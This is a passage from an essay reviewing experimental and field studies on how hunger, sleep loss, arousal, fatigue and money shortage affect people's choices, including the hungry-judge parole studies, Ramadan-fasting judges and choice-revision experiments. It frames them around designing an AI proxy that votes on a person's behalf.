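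Van Swieten and colleagues then fitted a model of learning to the choices. Hungry people were slower to update their estimates of how much each symbol's payments varied, and their taste for risk depended less on whether a pair paid well or badly. Hunger therefore seems to act at least partly on learning. It produced no significant change when the odds were stated, even though people took that test first, when the difference in hunger between the two sessions was greatest. Still, a significant result in one task and a non-significant one in the other doesn't prove that hunger affects the two differently.

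In *Objective Physiological Measurements but Not Subjective Reports Moderate the Effect of Hunger*, Shabat-Simon, Shuster and colleagues (2018) offered 46 students a choice between a small sure reward and a gamble with stated odds. Skipping breakfast after a 12-hour fast did not change how often they gambled. The researchers also measured hunger using alpha-amylase, an enzyme in saliva that rises after a meal. In the hungry session, students who were hungrier by this measure gambled more for money, but not significantly more for chocolate.

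The enzyme readings did not correlate with how hungry the students said they were. Shabat-Simon and colleagues take this as a reason to distrust the students' reports. The enzyme could equally be the unreliable measure, since it responds to sympathetic nervous system activity and rises during the day whether or not people eat.

| Experiment | People and length of fast | Comparison | Patience about money when hungry | Risk-taking when hungry |
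|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skrynka and Vincent | 50, 10 hours | Same people twice | Much lower | Not tested |
| De Ridder and colleagues, third experiment | 46, overnight | Different people | Higher, for large sums only | No significant change |
| Howard and colleagues | 33 women, 20 hours | Same people twice | No significant change | No significant change |
| Van Swieten and colleagues | 32, 14 hours | Same people twice | Not tested | Changed for learned risks only |
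| Shabat-Simon and colleagues | 46, 12 hours | Same people twice | Not tested | No overall change |

The length of the fast doesn't explain the pattern, since the longest fast had no significant effect on patience or risk-taking. Van Swieten and colleagues list other differences that might explain it. The earlier studies in which hungry people took more risks with stated odds gave no feedback and used each gamble only once, and most offered a choice between a gamble and a sure amount. In one of those studies, people who were very cautious when full became less cautious when hungry, while those who liked risk became more cautious. If the same happened here, averages would hide the individual changes. But hunger may not have caused those shifts, because people picked out for extreme scores in one session usually score closer to the middle in the next, whether or not they have eaten.

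### Whether hunger makes people think worse

There is only weak evidence that hunger damages people's reasoning while leaving their preferences unchanged. *Acute effects of fasting on cognitive performance* (Bamberg and Moreau, 2025) pooled 71 studies that compared fasted and fed adults. It found no meaningful difference across 3,484 healthy participants and 222 measures (University of Auckland, *Does fasting dull your mental edge?*, 2025). The median fast was 12 hours (HealthDay, *Cognitive performance remains stable during short term fasting for adults*, 2025), so the result applies better to someone who skipped breakfast than to a family that has run out of food.

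In the randomised trial *Stable cognitive performance while adapting to intermittent fasting*, participants said they concentrated less well while fasting, but they did no worse on the tests. A proxy that discarded every decision its user described as unfocused from hunger could therefore lose good evidence.

Howard and colleagues found that hungry women were more careful in one respect. Each of 25 grey boxes hid one of two colours, and the women could open as many as they liked before saying which colour was more common. When opening boxes did not reduce the prize, they opened 17.1 on average after fasting and 13.7 after eating. When each box reduced the prize, the difference was no longer significant. Howard and colleagues had predicted the opposite effect, and they suggest that hungry people may have wanted more certainty or had trouble stopping. But after fasting, the same women were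 worse at holding back a key press when they saw a picture they were not meant to respond to, especially a picture of food.

If hunger made choices noisier, people would contradict themselves more often, for example by choosing A over B at one set of prices and B over A at another where they could also have afforded A. Shabat-Simon and colleagues looked for such contradictions in 50 choices about how to divide money between two lotteries, and detected no effect of hunger. In a second task, students were offered a share of some money, and if they rejected it, neither they nor the person offering it got anything. Those who were hungrier by the saliva measure rejected more of the unfair offers. That looks more like a change in what people care about than a loss of reasoning, though this depends on the salivary enzyme being a reliable measure of hunger.

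A few experiments bear more directly on politics. In *Hunger Games*, Aarøe and Petersen (2013) gave fasting volunteers a soft drink containing either sugar or artificial sweetener. Those who got the sweetener, and so had lower blood sugar, expressed more support for social welfare. But when they had real money to divide with someone else, they gave away no more than the sugar group did. Aarøe and Petersen call the increased support "cheap talk" meant to get other people to share.

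If that result holds up, a proxy that learned from a person's survey answers would lean further towards welfare spending if the person was hungry when answering. Hunger would not produce this lean if the proxy learned from decisions about the person's own money. Häusser and colleagues (2019), in *Acute hunger does not always undermine prosociality*, ran four studies with 795 people and found no significant effect of hunger on sharing or cooperation. They did not test attitudes to welfare policy, so the two papers do not contradict each other. Neither paper provides much evidence about the well-known claim that judges rule more harshly before lunch, which is based on court records.

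### The hot-cold empathy gap

Whether people choose differently when hungry is a separate question from whether they can predict how they will choose. The economist George Loewenstein argued in *Out of Control* (1996) that calm people underestimate how much hunger, pain, craving or sexual desire will change what they do. He later named this error the hot-cold empathy gap. The gap also affects hungry people, who find it hard to imagine being full and so tend to buy too much when they shop before dinner.

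In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked office workers to choose a snack for delivery a week later. Some would receive it just after lunch, when they would probably be full, and others late in the afternoon, when they would probably be hungry. The researchers also asked some workers after lunch and others in the late afternoon. The figures below are the percentages who chose an unhealthy snack, such as a chocolate bar, over fruit.

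| When the worker chose | For delivery after lunch | For delivery in the late afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| After lunch, probably full | 26% | 56% |
| Late afternoon, probably hungry | 42% | 78% |

The workers chose more unhealthy snacks for the late afternoon, so they clearly expected to be hungrier then. But their hunger when they chose also affected their choices, by 16 percentage points for one delivery time and 22 for the other, although it had nothing to do with how hungry they would be in a week.

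When the snacks arrived, the workers could choose again, and more of them wanted something unhealthy. The increase included people who were in the same state as when they first chose, so the empathy gap can't be the whole explanation. People also find a treat harder to refuse when it is in front of them. Shabat-Simon and colleagues object that designs like this infer hunger from the time of day instead of measuring it. Workers in the late afternoon are also more tired and closer to going home.

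Fisher and Rangel (2014), in *Symmetry in Cold-to-Hot and Hot-to-Cold Valuation Gaps*, dealt with part of this objection by controlling when people ate and asking them to bid money for snacks. Hungry people bid about 20 cents too much for a snack they would eat when full, and full people bid about 19 cents too little for one they would eat when hungry. A different method therefore produced the same central finding, and full people's errors were about as large as hungry people's.

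People make similar mistakes with their own money. *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang, 2007) examined sales of cold-weather clothing. Customers were about 4 per cent more likely to return an item if the temperature was 30 degrees Fahrenheit lower on the day they ordered it. They seem to have bought partly for that day's weather, although the clothes would arrive later.

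Ariely and Loewenstein (2006), in *The Heat of the Moment*, studied a much stronger state, sexual arousal. Thirty-five male students answered questions about sex on a scale from 0 (no) to 100 (yes), either in their ordinary state or while aroused. When asked whether they would always use a condom with a new partner whose sexual history they didn't know, the men averaged 88 when calm and 69 when aroused. When asked whether they would keep trying to have sex after a date said no, they averaged 20 when calm and 45 when aroused.

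These differences are large, but the sample was small and every answer was hypothetical. The experiment shows that arousal changes men's predictions about their own behavior, but not which predictions were right. When calm, the men may have overestimated how well they would behave, or they may have exaggerated what they would do when they answered while aroused.

Later experiments with other procedures support the main result within limits. Skakoon-Sparling, Cramer and Shuper (2016), in *The Impact of Sexual Arousal on Sexual Risk-Taking and Decision-Making in Men and Women*, showed volunteers explicit or neutral videos and found that those who were more aroused had stronger intentions to take sexual risks. Imhoff and Schmidt (2014), in *Sexual Disinhibition Under Sexual Arousal*, also found an effect in both sexes, but it was largely specific to sexual matters. These experiments also relied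 on what people said they would do.

### Calm answers as forecasts

Suppose a proxy asks Ana on Sunday, when she is rested, whether she would want the courtyard closed at ten during a run of night shifts. Her answer meets every condition for a considered decision, but it is also a prediction of what she will want when she is tired, and it may be wrong. Many political questions require similar predictions. People voting on sick pay, emergency shelter or electricity rationing have to judge how bad it will be to be ill, homeless or without power, and most of them are well, housed and warm when they vote. Doctors face the same difficulty when patients' preferences change during labour or illness.

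More information may not be enough to correct this, since Fisher and Rangel's bidders knew when they would eat the snack, and Read and van Leeuwen's workers knew the delivery time. If a builder discards Ana's answers from the night shifts, the proxy loses its only first-hand evidence of what those weeks are like for her. But keeping them is also risky, because an exhausted Ana may be just as wrong about the rule she will want once she has slept.

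A builder can't correct calm answers by assuming that people always underestimate the effects of strain. In the studies for which Downey and colleagues could calculate an effect of opioid withdrawal, the effects were moderate to very large, but the participants had only imagined being in withdrawal. Downey and colleagues judged that real nicotine deprivation had a small effect at most. The drugs differ, so the comparison is loose. But Häusser and colleagues also found that people expected hunger to make others much less generous, while hunger had little effect on generosity in their experiments. People seem to underestimate how much they will want food when hungry, and may overestimate how much strain changes everything else.

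A proxy should therefore record whether an answer describes what a person wants now or what they expect to want later. It can then ask again when the expected situation arises. These experiments concerned snacks, clothes and sex, so the size of the error for any real policy is unknown.

### The case for emotion

The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued in *Descartes' Error* (1994) that people decide badly without emotion, so calling emotional decisions strained may make them sound worse than they are. He had studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain that helps connect emotion with choice. They reasoned well in tests but made disastrous decisions about work, money and other people.

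Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. When a choice turns out badly, the person has a bodily reaction such as sweating or a tight stomach. The brain associates that reaction with the choice, and when a similar option comes up again, the reaction or a trace of it returns and steers the person away before they have reasoned through the consequences. On this view, someone who has lost these signals has to reason through every consequence, and real decisions have too many for that.

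The main evidence comes from the Iowa Gambling Task. In *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) measured how much players sweated. Healthy players began to avoid the losing decks, and to sweat more when about to draw from one, before they could explain what was wrong with them. Patients with prefrontal brain damage did not develop this sweating response and kept drawing from the losing decks.

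The main criticism is that the healthy players may have known more than the researchers realised. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, questioned players in more detail during the game and found that those who were choosing well could usually already say which decks were better. If people know which deck to pick, the experiment gives no reason to think that an unconscious bodily signal guided them.

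Fellows and Farah (2005) offered another explanation of the patients' losses. In the standard task, the bad decks pay well at first, so players have to unlearn an early preference. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy people. The patients may therefore lose in the standard task because they have trouble unlearning that preference, not because they miss an emotional warning.

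Neither criticism shows that emotion is useless in decisions. Bodily reactions such as sweating could still help people who know less about their options than the card players did. But even if Damasio is right, his theory gives little support to de Ridder and colleagues, who use it to explain why hungry students chose better cards. They did not measure whether hunger made the students rely more on emotion. Damasio's markers are also reactions to the options, learned from experience with them, whereas the students' morning hunger had nothing to do with the decks.

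The same distinction applies to votes. A tenant who feels afraid while reading a proposal to weaken eviction rules may be reacting to what happened the last time a landlord gave her notice. If she is afraid because her child is in hospital that day, her fear has nothing to do with the proposal. The two votes would look alike in a log that recorded only her heart rate.

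## Field studies of tired, hungry and cash-poor decision makers

Researchers can deprive students of sleep or breakfast in a laboratory, but they cannot do this to a judge before a parole hearing. Field studies therefore rely on events that already strain people, such as long sessions, night shifts, religious fasts and the lean months before a harvest. The decisions in these studies have real consequences, but the cases people decide when tired may differ from those they decide when fresh, and most disputes in this field are about whether they do.

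### Parole hearings and meal breaks

In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight Israeli judges made on 50 days. Most were on parole requests, and the rest were on requests to change the terms of parole or imprisonment. A judge heard about 23 cases a day, spent roughly six minutes on each, and took breaks for a late-morning snack and lunch. At the start of each session, the judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65 per cent of the time. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65 per cent after the break.

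Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions tired the judges, who then chose the easier option of leaving things as they were. As evidence, they reported that favourable rulings took longer than rejections (7.4 minutes against 5.2) and had longer written verdicts (90 words against 47). But almost half of the rulings they counted as rejections were postponements, with a new review about a month later on average. A judge who postpones a hard case at the end of a long morning has not decided that the prisoner should stay in prison, and may even be trying to avoid a bad decision.

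Although the study is famous as evidence about hunger, it doesn't isolate hunger's effect, because a break gave the judges both food and rest and nobody measured how hungry or tired they were. When the researchers analysed the number of cases and the minutes since the last break together, only the number of cases predicted the rulings. This is weak evidence that the work of deciding mattered rather than hunger, because the two measures rose together so closely that the analysis can't separate their effects well.

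The comparison also assumes that prisoners heard late in a session had cases as strong as those heard early. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, examined the original data and 227 decisions from 12 more days, and interviewed hearing participants, including three lawyers and a judge. They concluded that the order was not random. Boards tried to finish the cases from one prison before a break, and usually heard prisoners without lawyers last. These prisoners are less likely to get parole, so the parole rate would fall during a session even if the judges never tired.

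Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they took legal representation into account. They did not report how much smaller it became, and they had data on which prison each prisoner came from for only five of the 50 days.

### A judge who never tires

Another objection concerns when judges stop for a break. In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) simulated a judge who makes no errors and never gets tired. The cases come in random order, and 36 per cent of them deserve a favourable ruling. Those cases take longer, as they did in the real data. If a case would overrun the rough time limit for a session, the judge leaves it until after the break.

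Suppose five minutes remain before the break. About 12 per cent of the favourable cases are short enough to fit, compared with 46 per cent of the unfavourable ones. About 13 per cent of the cases that fit are therefore favourable, although the judge's standards have not changed. The postponed cases, which are more often favourable, come first in the next session, so the favourable rate jumps after the break. In Glöckner's simulation, the favourable rate fell about as steeply as it did in the parole data.

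This explanation requires judges to have some idea of how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. Danziger and colleagues say that judges knew nothing about upcoming cases. But Glöckner found that a decline could appear even without such guesses, because Danziger and colleagues had left the last 5 per cent of each session's cases out of their graph. The case that pushes a session past its time limit is more likely to be a long one, and long cases are more often favourable, so leaving out the last cases removes favourable rulings from the end. (For the decline to appear in this version, each ruling also had to resemble the previous one slightly, as the real rulings did.)

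The simulation shows that a tireless judge could produce the pattern, but it can't show that this explains the Israeli judges' rulings. For *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) collected new data from the same setting, covering 804 rulings on new parole requests. This time they kept the cases at the end of each session and left out postponements. The share of prisoners who got parole fell from about 60 per cent to about 30 per cent, so the decline appeared again but was only about half as large as in the earlier data.

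Meier and colleagues compared 12 characteristics of early and late cases and found a clear difference in only one, whether a lawyer was present. The decline remained after they controlled for this. They also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that session planning was the main cause. But two of the four researchers also wrote the 2011 paper, and the new study is a discussion paper, a format economists use for preliminary work.

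The two papers also disagree about what determined the order of cases. Danziger and colleagues wrote in 2011 that the order almost always depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. Meier and colleagues report that, according to officials, the prison service set the order at random. Only about 40 per cent of prisoners in their data had a lawyer, so lawyers' arrival times could not have determined when the other prisoners' cases were heard.

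Prisoners who appeared later in a session were also more likely to return to prison in the following years. Meier and colleagues conclude that early release reduces reoffending, which would make many of the late refusals mistakes even by the parole system's own aims. That conclusion also depends on prisoners appearing in random order. If those with weaker cases came later, they would get parole less often and reoffend more often, however tired or hungry the judges were.

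Judges in these hearings probably did become less favourable as a session went on, though by much less than the well-known graph suggests. It is still unclear how much of the decline is due to hunger, fatigue or differences between cases. A proxy that learned from one judge's log would have the same difficulty separating these causes for every late refusal.

### Judges who fast during Ramadan

Another study of hungry judges, *Ramadan fasting increases leniency in judges from Pakistan and India* (Mehmood, Seror and Chen, 2023), found the opposite in half a century of records covering about half a million criminal cases and 10,000 judges. During Ramadan, observant Muslims neither eat nor drink between dawn and sunset. The month moves about 11 days earlier each year, and day length depends on latitude, so the daily fast is longer in some years and places than in others. Because courts assigned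 cases at random, judges with longer fasts should not have received systematically different defendants.

More intense fasting led Muslim judges to acquit more defendants. Their decisions also drew fewer appeals and fewer reversals by higher courts. Mehmood and colleagues found no increase in reoffending or in bias against people outside the judge's own group. If hunger simply made judges harsher or more careless, fasting should have led to fewer acquittals or more reversals.

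Acquitted defendants have no reason to appeal, so the extra acquittals could explain some of the drop in appeals. The drop is therefore weaker evidence of good judgement than it may seem, but it is not evidence that fasting judges made more mistakes.

Something other than hunger may have made the judges lenient. A longer fast makes a judge hungrier and thirstier, but it also prolongs a religious practice that many Muslims associate with mercy, self-control and charity. Ramadan also changes when people sleep, eat and see their families. Comparing Muslim judges with non-Muslim colleagues can remove the effect of the season, but it can't separate hunger from ritual, because the colleagues experience neither. To separate them, researchers would need to study judges who observe the month without fasting, perhaps for medical reasons, or judges who go without food for non-religious reasons.

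A decision made while fasting counts as strained under the definition used here. Yet a judge who takes Ramadan seriously may think he decides more conscientiously then than at any other time of year. If a builder filtered out every decision made while hungry, the proxy would not learn from the ones this judge values most.

### Decision fatigue at work

Danziger and colleagues' explanation drew on ego depletion, the theory that self-control uses up a limited mental resource. Roy Baumeister and colleagues argued for it in 1998 with an experiment in which students who had to eat radishes and resist chocolates gave up sooner on an unsolvable puzzle. Decision fatigue applies the same idea to long runs of choices.

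Large attempts to replicate ego depletion have failed. Glöckner cites one in which 23 laboratories tested 2,142 people and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, not significantly different from zero. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs and colleagues, 2021) reports another, in which 36 laboratories tested 3,531 people and found an effect of 0.06, also not significant. But the tasks in these experiments were short, so a full day of difficult work might still have an effect.

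In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) looked for decision fatigue among nurses who answer calls to Sweden's medical advice line. For each call, the nurse rates on a five-point scale how urgently the caller needs to see someone. The researchers explored an earlier set of calls, then registered their predictions and methods before obtaining the data for the main test. They predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings, as the safe choice, and would more often give their usual rating for the type of complaint.

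In the early afternoon, nurses finishing a morning shift work alongside nurses who have just started. Callers reach whichever nurse is free, so both groups get the same mix of patients. The morning nurses had worked for six and a half hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked for just over half an hour and taken about four. Across 9,648 calls during this overlap, the morning nurses' ratings were 0.05 standard deviations higher, with a 95 per cent interval from about zero to 0.10. Their odds of giving their usual rating were 7 per cent higher, with an interval from 6 per cent lower to 20 per cent higher. In a second comparison, of calls just before and just after breaks, both differences were small and in the opposite direction.

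Andersson and colleagues report that their data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the effect they predicted. This ratio overstates the evidence because it depends on how large an effect the researchers consider possible beforehand, and they allowed for enormous effects, which counts heavily against a small effect. The intervals are a better guide, and they are consistent with a slight effect of fatigue but not with a decline anything like the one in the parole data.

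The nurses' records also show how easily a false pattern of fatigue can appear. The nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8 per cent of calls at about eight in the morning, 19.3 per cent at about six in the evening and 21.1 per cent around midnight. This rise may reflect sicker callers rather than more tired nurses, because the callers change during the day and ordinary clinics close in the evening.

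Baer and Schnall (2021), in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, compared decisions by time of day. Over one month, 30 credit officers at a large bank made 26,501 decisions on requests by business customers to change the terms of their loans. For a typical loan, the officers approved about 36 per cent of requests before 11 a.m. The rate was 3 points lower between 11 and noon and 4 points lower in each of the next two hours. It had recovered by 3 p.m., then fell again by almost 4 points after 5.

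Baer and Schnall did more than most to rule out differences between cases. An electronic system assigned the requests, and the time of the decision did not generally predict whether a customer would repay, as it should have if riskier requests had come up around midday. They also checked that the longer time officers spent on approvals did not explain the result. But the bank did not record breaks, so it is unclear whether the afternoon recovery followed lunch. Its records also combined outright refusals with refusals that came with a counterproposal, even though drafting a counterproposal is not an officer's easiest option.

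Baer and Schnall also estimate that if the bank's officers had decided all day as they did in the early morning, they would have approved 569 more requests and the bank would have recovered another $509,023 that month. This estimate depends on approval itself making customers more likely to repay. Officers may instead have approved customers who looked more reliable for reasons missing from the bank's records, in which case fatigue would have cost the bank less.

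The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. In the bank's worst hour, the odds of refusal were about 21 per cent higher than in the early morning. The Swedish interval for nurses choosing their usual rating has an upper limit of 20 per cent. The studies measure different outcomes, so the comparison is rough, but both sets of data are compatible with a small effect. An effect of a few percentage points would matter to a bank that makes thousands of decisions a month, but it would be almost impossible to detect in one person's record of a few dozen votes.

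### Long ballots and short nights

Fatigue may also affect citizens in the voting booth. Augenblick and Nicholson (2016), in *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour*, compared votes on the same contest when it appeared at different positions on the ballot, which happened because some places had more local questions than others. Voters who had already made more decisions were more likely to abstain, vote for the status quo or pick the first candidate listed. Augenblick and Nicholson estimate that about 6 per cent of the propositions they studied failed because of this.

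Voting on a long ballot is much closer to a proxy's task than a parole hearing is. A proxy trained on such ballots might wrongly infer that a person dislikes change when that person was just tired by the twentieth question. A builder could test for this effect because each question's position on the ballot is easy to record, unlike hunger or mood.

Researchers have tested in three ways whether lost sleep keeps people from voting, starting with surveys. Young adults in the United States who slept badly were 7 to 14 percentage points less likely to report voting, and Germans who slept less than seven hours on weekend nights were about 5 points less likely. Poor sleepers may also have differed from other people in ways such as health or working hours. When the researchers compared American siblings, to allow for a shared upbringing, the difference was significant in one wave of the survey but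 not in the other.

The second test used time zones. Just east of a time-zone boundary in the United States, the sun rises and sets about an hour later by the clock than just to the west. People there go to bed later but still have to get up for work and school, so they sleep 20 to 25 minutes less. In official records, turnout was 2 to 5 percentage points lower on the eastern side. The gap was nearly three times as large in areas with more Black residents as in areas with fewer, which raises a question of fairness between citizens as well as accuracy. The method works only if sleep is the main thing that changes at the boundary. The researchers found few other differences in how people spent their time, but they could not check everything.

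In the third test, the researchers randomly assigned online workers to take a survey either in the afternoon or between three and five in the morning. The night group felt much sleepier and had slept about 40 minutes less. Fewer of them were willing to sign a petition for more recycling (by 6 points) or give money to the Red Cross (by 5.5 points), and fewer planned to vote (by 4 points), though only the petition result was statistically significant on its own. Combined, the three measures were about 5 points lower at night. About a third of the original participants did not return for this part. The night group was also still up at an unpleasant hour, so some of the effect may come from wanting to get the survey over with.

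The night group was just as likely to see voting as a civic duty. Tired people seem to hold the same view of participation but act on it less. None of the three tests measured which way tired people would have voted, so they give no evidence that sleep loss changes political preferences.

These studies do suggest that voting records lack votes from the weeks when people sleep badly. If Ana, the nurse in the housing cooperative, skips meetings during her night shifts, her record will consist mainly of rested decisions, even though nobody chose to train the proxy that way. A proxy that votes for her every week would then have to extrapolate to her night-shift weeks, for which it has the least evidence.

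### Before the harvest and before payday

A shortage of money can last much longer than a missed meal or a bad night's sleep. In *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (2013), Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues tested 464 sugarcane farmers in Tamil Nadu, India. These farmers receive most of their income at harvest, so the same family is short of money before it and better off afterwards. On a test of reasoning with patterns, the farmers averaged 4.35 correct answers before the harvest and 5.45 after it. They were also slower and made more errors before the harvest on a task that required suppressing an automatic response.

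Sugar mills stagger the harvest over several months, so the season doesn't easily explain the difference. According to Mani and colleagues, nutrition, physical work and stress don't explain it either. They argue that money worries leave people with less attention for everything else. In related experiments at a New Jersey shopping mall, poorer shoppers did worse on similar tests after thinking about how they would pay for an expensive car repair, while richer shoppers did not.

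Wicherts and Scholten (2013) reanalysed the mall experiments without dividing shoppers into rich and poor, and the result no longer held. They also thought the tests were too easy to reveal differences among the better-off shoppers. Mani and colleagues replied that the effect was still reliable when they combined their experiments, and that practice did not explain the farmers' improvement.

Later studies have mostly found smaller effects. Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016), in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, randomly assigned low-income Americans to take an online survey shortly before or after payday. The two groups did equally well on the cognitive tests, took similar risks and made decisions of similar quality. Before payday, people were more eager to have money immediately, but they were no more impatient in choosing when to do a tedious task. If being short of money had made them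 more impatient in general, both kinds of choice should have changed, so they probably wanted the money sooner because they needed it.

The few days before payday may be too mild a shortage to compare with the months before a harvest. But in *Poor and Rational*, Fehr, Fink and Jack (2022) found that shortage improved one kind of decision among farmers in Zambia. People tend to keep whatever item they receive first, even when offered an equally good one in exchange, and the farmers did this less when resources were scarce. O'Donnell and colleagues (2021) repeated 20 studies on the psychology of scarcity, many of which only prompted people to think about being short of something. They clearly reproduced some results and clearly failed to reproduce others.

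The payday result has a direct parallel in politics. Suppose that in the last week of the month a tenant supports an immediate rent rebate, and in the first week the same tenant supports a larger investment in insulation. An immediate rebate really is worth more to the tenant in the last week, so supporting it then may be an accurate judgment, even though a builder might treat it as a lapse caused by stress. To interpret the answer, the proxy would need data on how much money the tenant had at the time, and few people would want to provide that.

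### From other people's cases to one's own vote

Field data can show that strain changes decisions if something unrelated to the cases determines which ones tired people decide. The Swedish shift rota and the ballots that put the same question in different places both come close to this. But even these studies cannot show which of a person's decisions would have been different after a rest, because nobody in them decided the same case twice.

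Judges, nurses and credit officers also decide about other people, under standards set by someone else. Researchers can judge these decisions, at least roughly, by their outcomes, such as whether a higher court reverses the ruling or the borrower repays the loan. They can't judge a vote on closing a courtyard in the same way, because the vote partly expresses how the voter wants to live.

A judge's hunger also has no bearing on a prisoner's claim to parole, so any effect it has on the ruling is a fault. Ana's exhaustion after four night shifts is relevant to her vote, because the rule would affect how well she sleeps.

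## Studies in which people reconsider their own choices

Some researchers have shown people their own earlier choices and let them change their minds, which the field studies could not do. If someone withdraws a choice after seeing a problem with it, that is some evidence that the choice was an error by their own standards. These studies compare choices made with more and less thought but rarely vary stress, hunger or sleep, so they provide only indirect evidence about decisions made under those conditions.

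### Choosing a rule and then breaking it

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether people regard their own irrational choices as mistakes. Their 110 participants were mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. The study covered six rules that economists use to define rational choice. One of them, transitivity, requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C.

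In the first stage, participants decided whether to let each rule determine a later choice or to make that choice themselves. About 85 per cent picked any given rule. To check that people weren't agreeing to whatever they saw, the researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, and only about 10 per cent picked those. One decision, drawn at random at the end, determined what each person was paid, so careless answers could cost them money.

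In the second stage, participants made 33 choices between gambles. The researchers had selected choices in which people often break the rules. For example, someone might choose a 20 per cent chance of $10 over a 40 per cent chance of $6 and a 20 per cent chance of $7, but switch to the $6 gamble when the $7 one is removed. The $7 gamble is worse than the $10 one, so its presence makes the $10 gamble look better. Switching breaks the rule that an extra option shouldn't change which of two others a person prefers. People who had picked a rule as one they wanted to follow broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people who had not picked it, which is not a significant difference.

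In the third stage, participants saw each conflict on one screen, with the rule they had picked beside the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, give up the rule, do both or do nothing. Across 468 conflicts, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent, gave up the rule in 13 per cent and left the conflict in place in 37 per cent. The results differed a good deal between rules. (The rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding and a few other responses.)

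| Rule | Changed choices to fit | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the same choice when it comes up again | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Don't let an extra option change which of two you prefer | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Ignore a part that both gambles share | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Keep your preference when both gambles are mixed with the same third one | 34% | 16% | 47% |
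| Take the gamble with the better chance of beating any given amount | 29% | 21% | 49% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck call a choice a mistake if the person would not keep it after understanding the principle and how the choice breaks it. By that definition, nearly half of the conflicts between choices and principles involved a mistaken choice. But in another 13 per cent, people decided that the choice was right and the principle was wrong. If a proxy asked a person for general principles in a calm interview and then overrode every vote that conflicted with them, it would wrongly override the votes in cases like these.

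Removing a contradiction also doesn't show which choice was the bad one. The person in the example could choose the $10 gamble both times or the $6 gamble both times, and either would satisfy the rule.

The conflicts that people left alone are harder to interpret. Some participants may have wanted both the rule and the exception, others may not have understood the problem, and some were probably tired of revising. People left 31 per cent of conflicts in place at their first opportunity to revise and 40 per cent at their last, a difference that could be due to chance. In a version where turning down a rule cost $1, which led to more revisions per person, the share rose from 33 per cent at the first opportunity to 65 per cent at the last. If a proxy showed its principal thirty contradictory votes in one sitting, the principal might therefore be tired when choosing which votes to keep.

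### Disputes over the result

In a follow-up, Nielsen and Rehbeck tested 500 people online on the mixing rule and its opposite. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 31 per cent of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31 per cent as well. If people are as willing to follow a bad rule as a good one, their revisions are weak evidence that they have noticed an error.

Participants in the follow-up also took a cognitive reflection test, whose questions have obvious but wrong answers. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit the mixing rule about twice as often as they abandoned the rule (36 per cent against 17), while those who scored above average did each about equally often. Some participants may therefore have revised their choices out of deference to a rule that looked official.

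Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data rule by rule. Participants had picked each of the six rules more often than its opposite. But they were clearly more willing to change their choices to fit the rule than to fit its opposite for only two of the six, transitivity and the rule about extra options. The researchers then repeated the experiment online with 451 people, using only the rule about extra options, and found a smaller effect in the same direction. Participants corrected 21 per cent of their violations of the rule and 7 per cent of their violations of its opposite.

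Bayle and colleagues conclude that people don't see violations of the other four rules as mistakes. Their data don't support that conclusion for the rule about making the same choice again. People fixed 79 per cent of their conflicts with that rule, and the comparison failed mainly because so few people had picked the opposite rule that only seven conflicts with it arose.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) pose a stronger challenge in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*. They argue that the sensible rules looked better next to absurd ones than they would have alone, and that nobody gave participants a reason to break a rule. So they dropped the absurd rules and used gambles in which breaking a rule can make sense.

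In one of their problems, a single random draw decides the payoffs of two gambles. The first has a 20 per cent chance of €30 and a 42 per cent chance of €9. The second has the same chance of €30 but only a 38 per cent chance of €9, so the first has better odds. But there is a 20 per cent chance that the first pays nothing while the second pays €30. Someone who expects to regret that outcome bitterly may have a good reason to take the second.

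Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person later corrected it and endorsed the rule, and as intentional if the person kept the choice and rejected the rule. About 70 per cent of the violations they could classify were intentional. For the rule in the €30 example, though, intentional violations did not significantly outnumber mistakes. The overall figure also depends on the problems, which the researchers chose because regret might lead people to break the rules. Neither their 70 per cent nor Nielsen and Rehbeck's 47 per cent is an estimate of how often people err in ordinary life.

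Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (*Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, 2020) handled the problem of pressure better. They asked 596 Cornell students about hypothetical retirement investments, then showed them pairs of their answers. For each pair, students could say that it made sense to choose the same way both times or to choose differently. About half of the pairs were already consistent, so students could not infer from being asked again that they had made a mistake. Students who attended two sessions, two to four weeks apart, revised 46 per cent of the inconsistent pairs and 1.9 per cent of the consistent ones.

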